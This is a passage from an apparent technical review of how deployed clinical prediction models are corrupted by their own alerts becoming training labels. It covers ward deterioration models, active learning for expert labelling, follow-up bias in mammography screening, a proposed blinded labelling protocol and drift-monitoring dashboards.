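|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| 25% | 24% | 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% | 33% |
| 90% | 34% | 45% | 71% |
| 100% | 36% | 49% | 100% |

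At every reset, the hospital's own records show a false positive rate of exactly 20%. The table also shows that at a confirmation rate of 25%, the damage is small and soon stops growing, whereas at 100% the model ends up flagging every patient.

### The simulation on intensive care records

Adam and colleagues tested the loop on real patient data from MIMIC-IV, a research database of intensive care stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center from 1996 to 2019. They used 31,269 stays of at least 48 hours and 47 inputs, mostly vital signs and blood results. About 10% of the patients died, and the models predicted death. No clinician took part. The simulation worked as follows:

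1. Train a model on an initial set of patients, and choose a threshold that gives a set false positive rate, usually 20%.
2. Apply the model to the next batch of patients.
3. For each survivor whom the model wrongly flags, change the label to "died" with a probability that represents clinicians' trust in the model. Leave all other labels alone.
4. Update the model with the altered batch.
5. Reset the threshold to give the chosen false positive rate on the training and update data together.
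6. Measure the model on separate patients whose labels nobody has altered, then return to step 2.

With a logistic regression model, the false positive rate kept rising over dozens of updates. The AUC stayed stable because the false labels moved the boundary between "alert" and "no alert" towards healthier patients but left the order of the scores roughly the same. Adam and colleagues recommend monitoring the false positive rate instead. This works in their simulation because they know who would have survived. A hospital that calculates the rate from its own altered labels would see it fall, as in the invented ward.

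The AUC changes for some kinds of model. In a year-by-year test with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, updating on clean labels gave a better AUC than leaving the model unchanged after 1997. When the loop altered the labels, the unchanged model outperformed the updated one.

The update method also affected how quickly the false positive rate rose. It rose fastest when each update made a single small adjustment using only the newest batch. It rose slowest when every update included the original training data, because those correct labels offset the false ones. Refitting on the past year of data alone was among the worst methods, although earlier research on the same hospital's data had recommended it because it let models adapt quickly after a change of record system in 2008.

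Adam and colleagues then varied how much clinicians trusted the model. In one set of simulations, clinicians followed the model a fixed share of the time, from 50% to 90%, and otherwise used their own judgment. False positives rose considerably more slowly when clinicians trusted the model less. The clinicians' own error rate mattered much less than the model's.

In another set of simulations, trust fell as the model's false positive rate rose. This protected an XGBoost model (which adds decision trees one after another) but not the random forest. The simulated clinicians judged the model by its false positive rate on the original training patients. For the random forest, the threshold rose so quickly on new data that this rate fell, so trust rose while the model was getting worse. Performance figures from an old test set could mislead real clinicians in the same way.

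### How realistic the worst case is

Adam and colleagues describe their study as a worst-case analysis. At full trust, every false positive becomes a positive label. This assumption is not credible if the label is death. With 10% mortality and a 20% false positive rate, the model would cause the deaths of another 18% of patients in the first cycle, raising mortality to 28%, an increase any intensive care unit would notice. A real self-fulfilling loop would probably involve a much smaller group, such as patients for whom the team was already considering palliative care.

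The assumption of full trust is more plausible for labels that a clinician enters with a click, because a false confirmation harms nobody at the time and does not show up in the mortality figures. Even for these labels, the disagreements in the Toronto survey make full trust unlikely.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) examined lower rates of agreement with wrong alerts in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*. They define error amplification as the decline caused by updating a model on labels that its own errors have corrupted, and they exclude cases in which a correct prediction leads to the event being prevented. They compared a model with a 20% false positive rate, where half of the false positives become labels, with a model with a 10% rate, where all of them do. Both produce about the same number of false labels at first, but the first model deteriorated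 much less, so human correction helped more than an equivalent change in the threshold. The first model's remaining false labels are a random half of all its errors, whereas a stricter threshold removes only the errors with the lowest scores.

This advantage depends on clinicians correcting errors at random. If they tend to catch the obvious errors and accept the plausible ones, the remaining false labels will follow a pattern that the next version can learn.

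### A test for the loop, and what else can trigger it

The 2020 study also proposes detecting the loop by comparing the model's sensitivity, calculated from recorded labels, before and after it goes live. The hospital uses a t-test to check whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. A significant rise suggests that the model's predictions are becoming labels. In the invented ward, apparent sensitivity rises from 80% to 89%, which the test would detect easily.

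In the simulations, early detection depended on how much clean data the model had started with:

| Starting false positive rate | Training cases | New cases needed to detect the loop | False positive rate by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 40 | 25% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 440 | 5% |
| 20% | 100 | 30 | 46% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 20 | 19% |

These results come from simulations of a strong loop. Twenty patients would include only about two real deaths, so a hospital should not expect to detect a weaker loop that quickly. All the published runs included a loop, so they do not show how often the test would give a false alarm.

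It could do so often, because sensitivity also rises when a model improves. If a new version of the ward model caught 850 of 1,000 deteriorations instead of 800, the test would show a significant rise (p of about 0.003) even with perfect labels. Sensitivity also rises when the threshold is lowered, when a change in patients makes deterioration easier to predict, or when everyone with an alert is tested, which finds real cases that staff used to miss. The share of events that CHARTwatch flagged, for example, rose after launch. Self-fulfilling labels could have contributed, since the outcome includes transfer to intensive care, which an alert may prompt, but the pandemic could also have contributed.

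The test can also miss a real loop. Suppose staff in the invented ward prevent 200 of the 800 events that the model correctly predicts, and confirm 200 of the 1,800 false alerts. The records then show 800 alerts with an event and 1,800 without, the same as if every label were right. No test based on these four counts could reveal that 400 labels are wrong. An independent review of a random sample of alerts would reveal errors at least among the labels copied from false alerts.

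### Removing suspect labels

Adam and colleagues tried three ways of cleaning the update data in 2020, and compared them with an ideal method that removes exactly the false labels:

- *Drop every flagged patient.* This came closest to the ideal.
- *Drop positive cases at random* until the event rate returns to its original level. This worked almost as well.
- *Drop the flagged patients with the lowest scores*, on the theory that they are the likeliest errors. This did worse than dropping cases at random.

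The success of random dropping is surprising because it doesn't lower the share of false labels. In the invented ward, the team would remove 900 of the 1,900 recorded events. About 426 of these would be false and 474 real, so 47% of the remaining events would still be false. The method probably helped because it gave the new data less weight relative to the clean training set. It assumes that the true event rate has not changed, so in an outbreak it would discard real cases.

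Dropping all flagged patients in the invented ward leaves 7,400 stays with only 200 events, and a model trained on these alone would learn that almost nobody deteriorates. The method can work only if the original training data are kept as well. Adam and colleagues add that it improved the AUC on MIMIC-IV even without a feedback loop, so part of its success may be specific to that dataset.

The 2022 paper tested more sophisticated methods of finding false labels. One retrains the model without a given case to see whether performance improves. Another, Data Shapley, estimates each case's contribution across many possible training sets. Both were too slow for MIMIC-IV, so Adam and colleagues tried them on two non-medical datasets, one on income and one on credit risk. On the credit data, none of the methods found the loop's false labels more often than random guessing. These labels are harder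 to find than random errors because the loop places them on cases the model already classifies as positive.

On MIMIC-IV, dropping all flagged patients again did best. A method that reweights cases using a clean validation set came next, although it slowed learning when there was no loop. Adam and colleagues recommend a less demanding adjustment called Hausman rescaling, in which the developer specifies how often a negative case receives a positive label. Training then pushes predictions less strongly towards certainty. They set this figure to the model's false positive rate, which is correct only if every false alert becomes a label. A hospital would need to measure how often patients without the event receive a false label. In the invented ward, this happens to only 10% of them, although the false positive rate is 20%.

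### Choices made before release

The alert threshold that developers choose before release also affects the strength of the loop. Developers often choose the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. On MIMIC-IV, this produced a false positive rate of 19%. Adam and colleagues showed that a stricter threshold, with a false positive rate of 9%, gave a somewhat lower F1 score at first but a better model after several years of updates. They suggest simulating a series of updates on past data and choosing the threshold with the best average performance across the series.

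With clean labels and enough data, a neural network with four hidden layers outperformed logistic regression. But with a feedback loop and an initial false positive rate of 20%, the network deteriorated much faster than logistic regression because it was flexible enough to learn the false labels. Standard methods that limit a network's flexibility substantially reduced the damage. At an initial rate of 10%, model size made no clear difference.

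Many small updates did more damage than a few large ones only when the developer discarded old training data.

A shadow run, a common safety check before release, cannot detect this loop. In a shadow run, which Adam and colleagues call a silent trial, the model makes predictions for live patients but clinicians do not see them. Clinicians therefore cannot agree with a wrong alert, and the labels stay independent of the model until it goes live.

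### When the prediction harms the patient and still looks accurate

The feedback loop described so far causes damage only after the model is retrained. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a model can also harm patients before any retraining, while its AUC holds steady or rises.

The paper's example is palliative radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital has treated all of these patients, but wants to stop giving radiotherapy to those with too little time left to benefit, because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because they have the worst prognosis. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would have benefited most.

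This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect on the AUC. Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive six months, and the model's AUC is 0.60. After the change, only 20 patients with fast-growing tumours survive. Twenty more patients have died, but the AUC rises to 0.71 because the gap in survival between the groups is wider.

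The proof rests on the same reasoning. It assumes one treatment, one yes-or-no patient feature, and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. The model then changes treatment for only one of the two groups. If the AUC rises, the gap between the groups has widened, and the direction of the policy shows whether the affected group got better or worse:

| Whom the hospital now treats | Whom it treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
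|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

A ward alert that brings extra care to high-risk patients is closest to the last row of the table, where a falling AUC is a good sign. The proof does not cover real wards, where doctors already treat some patients and not others. The paper offers the table for judging past deployments and recommends randomised trials for new models. In its numerical experiments, harmful models with a rising AUC appeared even without extreme treatment effects.

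By a second theorem, if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes made no difference to the outcome. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survive after treatment stops. Checking calibration therefore detects a change that can't be seen in the AUC.

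Retraining removes this signal, as it did for the patients excluded from ECMO in the previous section. The retrained model predicts 20% survival and stays well calibrated as long as the policy lasts.

### How independent clinicians' answers are

The damage from copied labels depends on how often clinicians accept a wrong alert. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the colonoscopy study described below, define automation bias as deferring to an AI suggestion even when it is incorrect. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University of London, suggests one reason for this bias. Clinicians who wrongly overrule the system have to defend that decision, so agreeing may feel less risky.

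Experiments on image reading suggest that AI support also changes how clinicians look. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) cite a mammography experiment in which physicians detected significantly less when they expected AI support, and an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors watching colonoscopy videos moved their eyes less when AI marked possible polyps. In a letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov add that doctors in the eye-tracking experiment misread normal tissue as polyps more often with AI, which is the kind of error that would turn a false alert into a false label. A ward nurse responding to a deterioration alert works under very different conditions, so a hospital still needs to measure how often its own false alerts become false labels.

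*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Budzyń and colleagues, examines whether doctors become worse at finding disease without AI after working with it. Four Polish centres introduced a polyp detection system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The team compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

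The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) or a cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change.

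There are good reasons to doubt that this was a loss of skill. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for other patients, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre that the heavier workload could explain the fall, and that three months is very short for doctors with 27 years of experience to lose a skill. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the scope, which strongly affects detection. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, as would happen if those earlier rates had been high by chance. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues call the study hypothesis-generating.

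*Reply to Henry and East* (2026) discusses contrary evidence from a long-term study by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, in which doctors with high detection rates kept their improved performance in later procedures without AI. That study was also observational, and the same doctors alternated between working with and without AI. The two studies together don't settle the question, but a randomised crossover trial, which Budzyń and colleagues recommend, could help.

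If the loss of skill is real, it would produce a different kind of label error. A pathologist examines the polyps a doctor removes and can correct a false mark, but a missed polyp never reaches the laboratory, and the record shows a normal colon. At the rates in the Polish study, about 60 more patients in every 1,000 would have an unrecorded adenoma. Turning the AI off for some patients would not fully restore independent labels, because the doctors would still have been exposed to it.

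The same doubt applies to language-model tools that draft notes or messages and learn from clinicians' edits or ratings. A clinician may leave a draft unedited because it is correct or because they had no time to check it. The intensive care simulations and the colonoscopy study did not test such tools, so their figures do not show how fast these tools would drift.

Adam and colleagues suggest measuring the model's influence directly by having clinicians record an opinion before seeing the prediction and another immediately afterwards, for a random sample of patients. Comparing the two shows how often the prediction changed the clinician's mind, and developers can leave out cases where it appears unreliable. In the invented ward, this could show how many of the 900 false confirmations came from clinicians who had thought the patient was stable until the alert appeared.

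## Choosing which cases clinicians label

Experts have to review charts to produce labels that do not depend on an alert, and in the invented ward they might manage 400 of the 10,000 stays in a cycle. Active learning, in which the system selects the cases that experts label, can make those 400 reviews more useful for training. It also creates its own feedback loop, because the current model's scores determine which patients the next version learns from.

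### The procedure and its selection rules

Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, sets out the pattern that most versions follow. On a ward it would work like this:

1. Experts label a few stays drawn at random from a large unlabelled pool.
2. The training program fits a model to the labels so far.
3. The model scores every stay that still has no label, and a selection rule picks the one whose label should help most.
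4. An expert reviews that stay and records an answer.
5. The team adds the answer to the training set, refits the model and returns to step 3 until the budget for reviews runs out.

The most common selection rule is uncertainty sampling. *Active Learning for Forecasting Severity among Patients with Post Acute Sequelae* (2025), a study of long COVID, scores each patient by the gap between the predicted probabilities of the two possible answers and picks the one with the smallest gap. A patient with a 52% predicted risk has a gap of 0.04 (0.52 minus 0.48), and one with a 95% risk has a gap of 0.90, so the expert labels the first. *Pre-AF 13* (2026) used the same idea to choose cardiology records for doctors to annotate.

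Query by committee trains several models and picks the cases on which they disagree. Farthest-first traversal picks the unlabelled case farthest from its nearest labelled neighbour, regardless of any model's predictions. This spreads the labels across many kinds of patients, but it may also send clinicians oddities to review, such as a recording from a broken sensor.

The number of labels these rules save depends on the task. Mussmann and Liang (2018) tested uncertainty sampling on 21 datasets and found that the savings shrank as the final model's error rate rose. In their theoretical analysis, the saving is roughly inversely proportional to that error rate, so a task with 20% error would offer about a tenth of the saving of a task with 2%. Ward deterioration is hard to predict even with good labels, so the savings there are likely to be modest.

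Most of the evidence on how to select cases comes from simulations that reuse old labels, as Vaaras, Airaksinen and Räsänen (2026) point out in *Evaluating Interactive 2D Visualization as a Sample Selection Strategy*. These simulations leave out how the selection affects the person labelling, who may tire of a long run of hard cases. Vaaras and colleagues had 12 people label infants' movements and the emotion in speech recorded in a neonatal intensive care unit. Farthest-first traversal did best on infant movement when each model learned from one person's labels, but random selection was the safest choice when the number or expertise of the annotators was uncertain. The experiment did not test uncertainty sampling.

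### Errors the model is sure about

Uncertainty sampling has a more serious weakness than small savings. Dasgupta illustrates it with a model that can only set a threshold on one measurement. In medical terms, suppose everyone above the threshold counts as ill, and the patients fall into four groups, from the lowest values to the highest:

| Share of patients | True state |
|---|---|
| 45% | Healthy |
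| 5% | Ill |
| 5% | Healthy in the lower half, ill in the upper half |
| 45% | Ill |

The best threshold lies just below the second group. It misclassifies only the healthy half of the third group, an error of 2.5%. But if the random starting labels all come from the two large groups, the first threshold falls between them, in the third group. The patients with the most uncertain predictions are always in the third group, so the expert never sees anyone from the second. The model settles on a threshold with 5% error and stays there even with unlimited labels, because it classifies the whole second group as healthy with high confidence.

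With ten random starting labels, there is a 60% chance that none comes from the second group. With 100 labels, that chance falls below 1%. But if a group makes up one patient in a thousand, there is still a 90% chance that 100 random labels include none from that group.

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, call such confident errors "unknown unknowns". Their method groups cases by similarity and the model's confidence. An expert checks cases across the groups, and the method then selects more cases from groups where errors turn up.

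Feedback-loop drift tends to produce confident errors. For example, if clinicians successfully treat patients with a dangerous pattern of vital signs, a model retrained on those patients' outcomes may give the pattern a 5% risk. Uncertainty sampling, which selects the cases the model is least sure about, would rarely send such patients to a reviewer, so the error would remain after the next round of labelling.

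### Weighting the labels, and what weights cannot recover

Reviewing a random sample of the cases the model did not select gives experts a chance to find these errors. Suppose the team reviews the 200 stays in the invented ward with predicted risks closest to 50%, plus 200 drawn at random from the other 9,800. Each of those 9,800 stays has a 1 in 49 chance of review, so each one drawn represents 49 stays. The first 200 were certain to be reviewed, so each represents only itself.

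| | Stays | Reviewed | Events found | Weight | Estimated events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the model | 200 | 200 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Drawn at random | 9,800 | 200 | 18 | 49 | 882 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 118 | | 982 |

With weights, the team would report events in 9.8% of stays, close to the true 10%, rather than the unweighted 29.5% (118 of 400).

Inverse-probability weighting counts each label as one divided by its chance of selection. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009) built a method on this weighting in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*. As each case arrives, the program calculates a probability p and requests a label with that probability. Each labelled case enters training with weight 1/p. They proved that the method eventually finds the best model of its type, provided p never falls below a fixed minimum above zero.

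Weighting makes the estimate noisier. One more event among the 200 random stays would add 49 to the estimate of 882, whose 95% confidence interval runs from about 570 to 1,350. A case with a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection would count 1,000 times if selected, so a single mistaken review could distort the result. Beygelzimer and colleagues' simplest guarantee allows the number of labels to rise to 2/p² times what ordinary learning needs, where p is the minimum chance of selection. At a minimum of 10%, that is 200 times as many, although their experiments needed fewer labels than ordinary learning did.

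When a program picks cases one at a time from a fixed pool, each pick changes the chances of the remaining cases, and simple 1/p weights are no longer exact. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive a weight that corrects for this. For the case picked at step m, it is

weight = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

where N is the size of the pool, M is the total number of labels, and q is the chance the case had of being the next pick. If every remaining case had the same chance, the weight is exactly 1.

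Farquhar and colleagues found that these weights improved training for simple models such as linear regression, but could be useless or harmful for neural networks, where the bias towards informative cases sometimes helps the model generalise. A team might therefore reasonably train a neural network without the weights, but it still needs them to estimate accuracy from actively selected cases.

Weighting cannot correct for cases that had no chance of selection. In the invented ward, the model makes 2,000 errors (1,800 false alerts and 200 missed events), an error rate of 20%. If the hospital reviews only patients with alerts, the other 7,400 have no chance of review. Even with perfect weights, the team would estimate an error rate of 18% and find no missed events. To fix this for any selection rule, Farquhar and colleagues suggest ignoring the rule with a small fixed probability and picking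 a case at random. The program has to save each case's chance of selection at the time of selection, because it may be impossible to reconstruct after a new version replaces the model.

Weights correct only for the choice of cases, and do not restore events that treatment prevented.

### Sorting real alarms from artefact

The most direct clinical tests of active learning have involved bedside monitors. A loose finger probe can look like a fall in oxygen, and the task is to separate such artefacts from real alarms. *Artifact adjudication for vital sign step-down unit data can be improved* (Fiterau, Dubrawski and colleagues, 2014) used alerts from a step-down unit, a ward that provides closer monitoring than usual but not intensive care. Two experts had labelled 812 alerts, 240 of them for oxygen saturation. The program selected alerts from a pool of those 240, and the team revealed each label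 only when its alert was selected.

Uncertainty sampling reached an AUC of 0.85 with 18% of the labels (about 40 alerts). Information gain, a rule that favours the labels expected to give the model the most information, reached 0.88 with 25% (about 60 alerts). Each test used only about 24 alerts, so the AUCs are rough. The abstract compares several active-learning rules but gives no result for random selection, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in labelling came from choosing the cases well.

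A year later, in *Semi automated adjudication of vital sign alerts in step-down units*, the same group (Fiterau, Dubrawski and colleagues, 2015) showed two experts a simple plot of each alert's most informative features before the full chart. The experts settled 23 of 40 alerts correctly from the plot alone, which roughly halved the labelling effort. They disagreed with each other on 10 of the 40, and that much disagreement limits how accurate any label can be, whichever rule selects the cases.

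*Using supervised machine learning to classify real alerts and artifact* (Chen, Dubrawski and colleagues, 2016) was the largest study of the series, with 2,153 patients. Four experts labelled 576 alerts for training and 397 for testing. Three minutes into an alert, the models separated real alerts from artifact with an AUC of 0.87 for oxygen saturation and blood pressure and 0.97 for breathing rate. There were too few heart-rate alerts to build a model for them. Active learning appears to have selected the test alerts as well as the training alerts, so without weights to correct for that selection, these figures describe the selected alerts and may not hold for all alerts on the unit. A related abstract, *Machine learning can reduce rate of monitor alarms* (Hravnak, Chen and colleagues, 2016), estimated that filtering out artifact in this way would cut total alarm time by 31%.

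*Accelerating Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a more recent preprint on children recovering from heart surgery, started from a far larger archive of 1.6 million hours of unlabelled heart tracings. Its team first collected 154.9 hours of labelled tracings by conventional means and trained a preliminary model. They then combined uncertainty sampling with a search for segments resembling known examples of junctional arrhythmia, a rhythm disorder that can follow surgery. About 60% of the segments the search retrieved were correct, and the final set held 189.2 labelled hours from 1,447 patients. This kind of search is efficient for a rare rhythm, but it is likely to miss forms that look different from the known examples.

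Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, tested a model that keeps an alarm, suppresses it, or defers to a person when unsure. They did not use active learning, but the deferred alarms would supply cases for it. The test used VTaC, a public set of alarms for ventricular tachycardia (a dangerous fast heart rhythm), 71% of which are false. According to *SL-S4Wave* (2026), at least two experts labelled each of the 5,037 alarms in VTaC. Syed and Yasaei's model had an AUC of 0.953 and suppressed 74.8% of the false alarms and 1.5% of the genuine ones.

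Out of 1,000 such alarms, the system would suppress about 531 false alarms and 4 genuine ones. If a hospital sent experts only the deferred alarms for labelling, nobody would review those 4, and no clinician response would reveal them because they never sounded. The hospital would also have to send the experts a random sample of suppressed alarms.

None of these studies describes an alarm system that learned from clinicians during live use. In the title of Chen and colleagues' paper, "online" means that the model processed recorded data in time order. The University of Pittsburgh, which offers the technology for licensing, states that initial studies have shown less alarm fatigue and better clinical outcomes, but the publication it lists is the same Chen study.

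Recorded data also limit how accurately experts can label cases. In *Artifacts annotations in anesthesia blood pressure data by man and machine* (Pasma, Wesselink and colleagues, 2020), two research assistants marked artefacts while watching operations, and a third person marked them later from the recordings. The later marks caught only 32% of those made live, according to the review *What is new in hemodynamic monitoring and management?*. A committee looking at a stored tracing cannot see what someone in the room can, such as a surgeon leaning on the blood pressure line. Expert labels of stored alarms may therefore miss many artefacts even when all the experts agree.

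### Partial verification in screening

Screening leads to partial verification because the decision to investigate determines who gets a reliable label. Women whom the readers recall after a mammogram get more imaging and, if needed, a biopsy. The others go home, and a cancer the readers missed may surface months or years later.

An invented round of 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer, shows the effect:

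| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| Not recalled | 20 | 9,580 | 9,600 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

Soon after the screening round, the programme knows of 60 cancers, all in women whom the readers recalled, so sensitivity appears to be 100%. Once follow-up has revealed the other 20 cancers, the estimate falls to 75% (60 of 80). Specificity hardly changes, so monitoring it would not reveal that the early sensitivity estimate was too high.

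A model trained on the early labels learns from 20 images of cancer marked "healthy". These labels also make a more sensitive model look worse than the readers. If an AI flags 58 of the 60 known cancers and 10 of the 20 missed ones, its true sensitivity is 85%, ten percentage points above the readers'. Measured against the early labels, its sensitivity is 97% and the readers' is 100%, and the 10 extra cancers it finds count as false alarms.

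*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, 2022) describes the same problem in hospital records, where developers often label untested patients negative. If clinicians test one group less often than another at the same risk, more of the sick patients in that group are labelled healthy. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) notes that a model trained only on tested patients could in principle estimate risk correctly but may not correct the labelling bias. In the invented round, 15% of recalled women have cancer, compared with 0.8% of all women screened, so a model trained only on recalled women would have very few ordinary mammograms to learn from.

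A random audit is also less useful in screening than on the ward. Only 1 in 480 of the women not recalled has cancer, so a review of 200 of them would include no cancers about two times in three. Programmes therefore have to rely mainly on follow-up.

### What follow-up showed in mammography

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, measured how much follow-up changes the result. They used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two English centres, with up to 39 months of follow-up, and compared two human readers with one human reader plus an AI from Google. The follow-up added interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, and cancers found at the next round. The table gives the share of cancers that at least one reader in each pair flagged, before other readers settled disagreements:

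| Cancers counted | Number | Two human readers | One reader and the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screening | 352 | 100% | 99% |
| Plus interval cancers | 488 | 76% | 81% |
| Plus cancers found at the next round | 723 | 56% | 65% |

The two readers were guaranteed to score 100%, because screening could find a cancer only if one of them had flagged it. The AI looks slightly worse than the reader it replaced when judged only on cancers found at screening, but better when cancers found during follow-up are included. It also flagged more healthy women. Specificity was 88% for the pair that included the AI and 91% for the two human readers.

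Much of the difference between published sensitivity figures comes from the choice of follow-up period. In Warren and colleagues' study, the two-reader arm had a sensitivity of 48% after arbitration, in which a pair of readers makes the final decision. Leaving out cancers found at the next screening round would raise it to 68%. The Swedish randomised trial MASAI, reported by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers within two years. The trial's comparison group had a sensitivity of 73.8%, according to epocrates, a medical reference service.

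In the same study, arbitrators correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 healthy women and wrongly overruled it on 93 women who had or later developed cancer. If those decisions were used as training labels, 96% would be correct. But the 93 wrong labels would make the next version less likely to flag the cancers that people miss. Of those 93 cancers, 80 were found only after the original screening.

Labelling every later cancer as "missed" would also be wrong. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined 46 interval cancers and judged 17% to be false negatives and 41% true negatives; the rest showed minimal signs. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, found no visible signs in 69% of 119 interval cancers. Before training,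 a developer has to choose between the labels "cancer visible on this image" and "cancer within three years".

The location the AI marks also matters. Warren and colleagues' AI flagged 27% of women with interval cancers but marked the correct spot in only 16%. A label for the whole examination would count the AI as correct even when it flagged a woman with cancer but marked the wrong spot.

Follow-up records can be incomplete. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion study, found that local databases could lack interval cancers, so known cases had to be added to match national figures. A hospital using only its own records would label some women with missed cancers as healthy in its training data. Cancer can also appear after a woman is recalled and cleared. In *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process*,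 5 of the 1,969 recalled women who had no cancer found at screening developed an interval cancer within two years.

### A labelling protocol

The following protocol is a proposal based on this evidence; nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. *Select cases in two streams.* Let the model choose some cases for training, and draw others at random from everyone else, including patients with no alert and alarms that the system suppressed. Save each case's chance of selection. How many random cases the hospital needs depends on the size of the change it wants to detect.

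2. *Blind two readers.* Each reader works without the model's score, the alert, the first clinician's response or the other reader's answer. This guards against the automation bias described in the previous section. For a prediction, hide everything recorded after the time of the score until the readers have given their first answer. For artefacts, have someone at the bedside mark a random sample of alarms as they happen, because later review can miss so many.

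3. *Adjudicate disagreements.* A third expert or a small committee decides, still without seeing the model's output. Keep the original answers, since the rate of disagreement shows how reliable the labels are. Allow the answer "unable to classify", as the expert committee did in Hravnak, Chen and colleagues' *Machine learning can classify vital sign alerts as real or artifact* (2015). Forcing a choice would turn doubtful cases into false certainty.

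4. *Store the response and the disease in separate fields.* The program should never fill in "no disease" because a clinician clicked "dismissed". Record treatment separately too.

5. *Wait before making a label final.* For breast screening every three years, a negative label could become final after the next round, or after 39 months with a check against national cancer records. A woman who moves away without follow-up stays "unknown". On a ward, the wait is the prediction window plus the time that late test results and coding take to arrive.

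Two example records show how the fields work together:

| Field | Ward patient with a dismissed alert | Woman not recalled after a mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician response | Dismissed, already on antibiotics | Not recalled |
| Disease or event | Present | Unknown |
| Basis for that answer | Two blinded readers agreed | None yet |
| Treatment | Antibiotics, started before the alert | None |
| Chance of selection for review | 1 in 49 | Not selected |
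| Label status | Final | Provisional until follow-up ends |

The team should hold back the labels from each screening round until the waiting period has ended for everyone in it, then release them together. A biopsy can confirm a cancer within weeks, but a healthy woman's label takes three years to become final. If the team trained on each label as soon as it became final, the training data from the most recent rounds would consist almost entirely of cancers.

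## Building a dashboard that shows drift

Reviewers who work without seeing the alert produce reliable labels, but slowly and in small numbers. Between reviews, a hospital has to watch for drift using data its systems already record. A monitoring dashboard brings these data together in layers. The times below assume that the invented ward's 10,000 patient stays are spread over a year, which gives about 190 stays and 50 alerts a week.

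| Layer | What it can detect | How soon | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data feeds | Missing or late data, changed codes, failed runs | Minutes to days | Data that arrive on time but now mean something else |
| Input distributions | New kinds of patients, equipment or testing habits | Days to weeks | Wrong labels, which leave the inputs unchanged |
| Alert volume | A shift in the model's scores, whatever the cause | Days to weeks | Whether the extra alerts are correct |
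| Clinician responses | Alert fatigue, over-reliance, a poor fit with the ward's work | Weeks | Whether the clinician or the model was right |
| Calibration and error rates | A mismatch between predictions and labels | Weeks on a ward, years in screening | Errors that the labels share with the model |
| Subgroups | Damage confined to one group of patients | Much later than for the whole ward | Small groups, and groups nobody thought to define |
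| Patient outcomes | Harm, or a benefit that has disappeared | Months | The cause |
| Model version | A jump that coincides with a release | As soon as the affected layer shows it | Small losses that add up, unless the team also compares each version with the first |

### Data feeds and inputs at the Mayo Clinic

In *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, Faust, Wilson and colleagues describe a hospital's own dashboard in unusual detail. It monitors Control Tower, a Mayo Clinic model that identifies inpatients who may need palliative care. The model has 126 inputs and makes about 80,000 predictions a day. The dashboard compares the last two weeks of inputs and predictions with the training data, and ranks the inputs by their importance to the model so that staff can check the most influential ones first. It also tracks missing values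 and the daily number of predictions.

The team published a sample of 14 problems logged between 2019 and 2023. Thirteen were technical, such as database delays and unannounced server restarts. The other was a gradual fall in the number of troponin tests, which measure heart damage. It happened because the laboratory had adopted a new code for the test that the model's data pipeline did not recognise. The team fixed this without retraining by linking the new code to the old input. Faust and colleagues point out that a continuously learning model could instead have learned a new relationship with the missing results. Periodic retraining carries the same risk if nobody checks the data feeds first.

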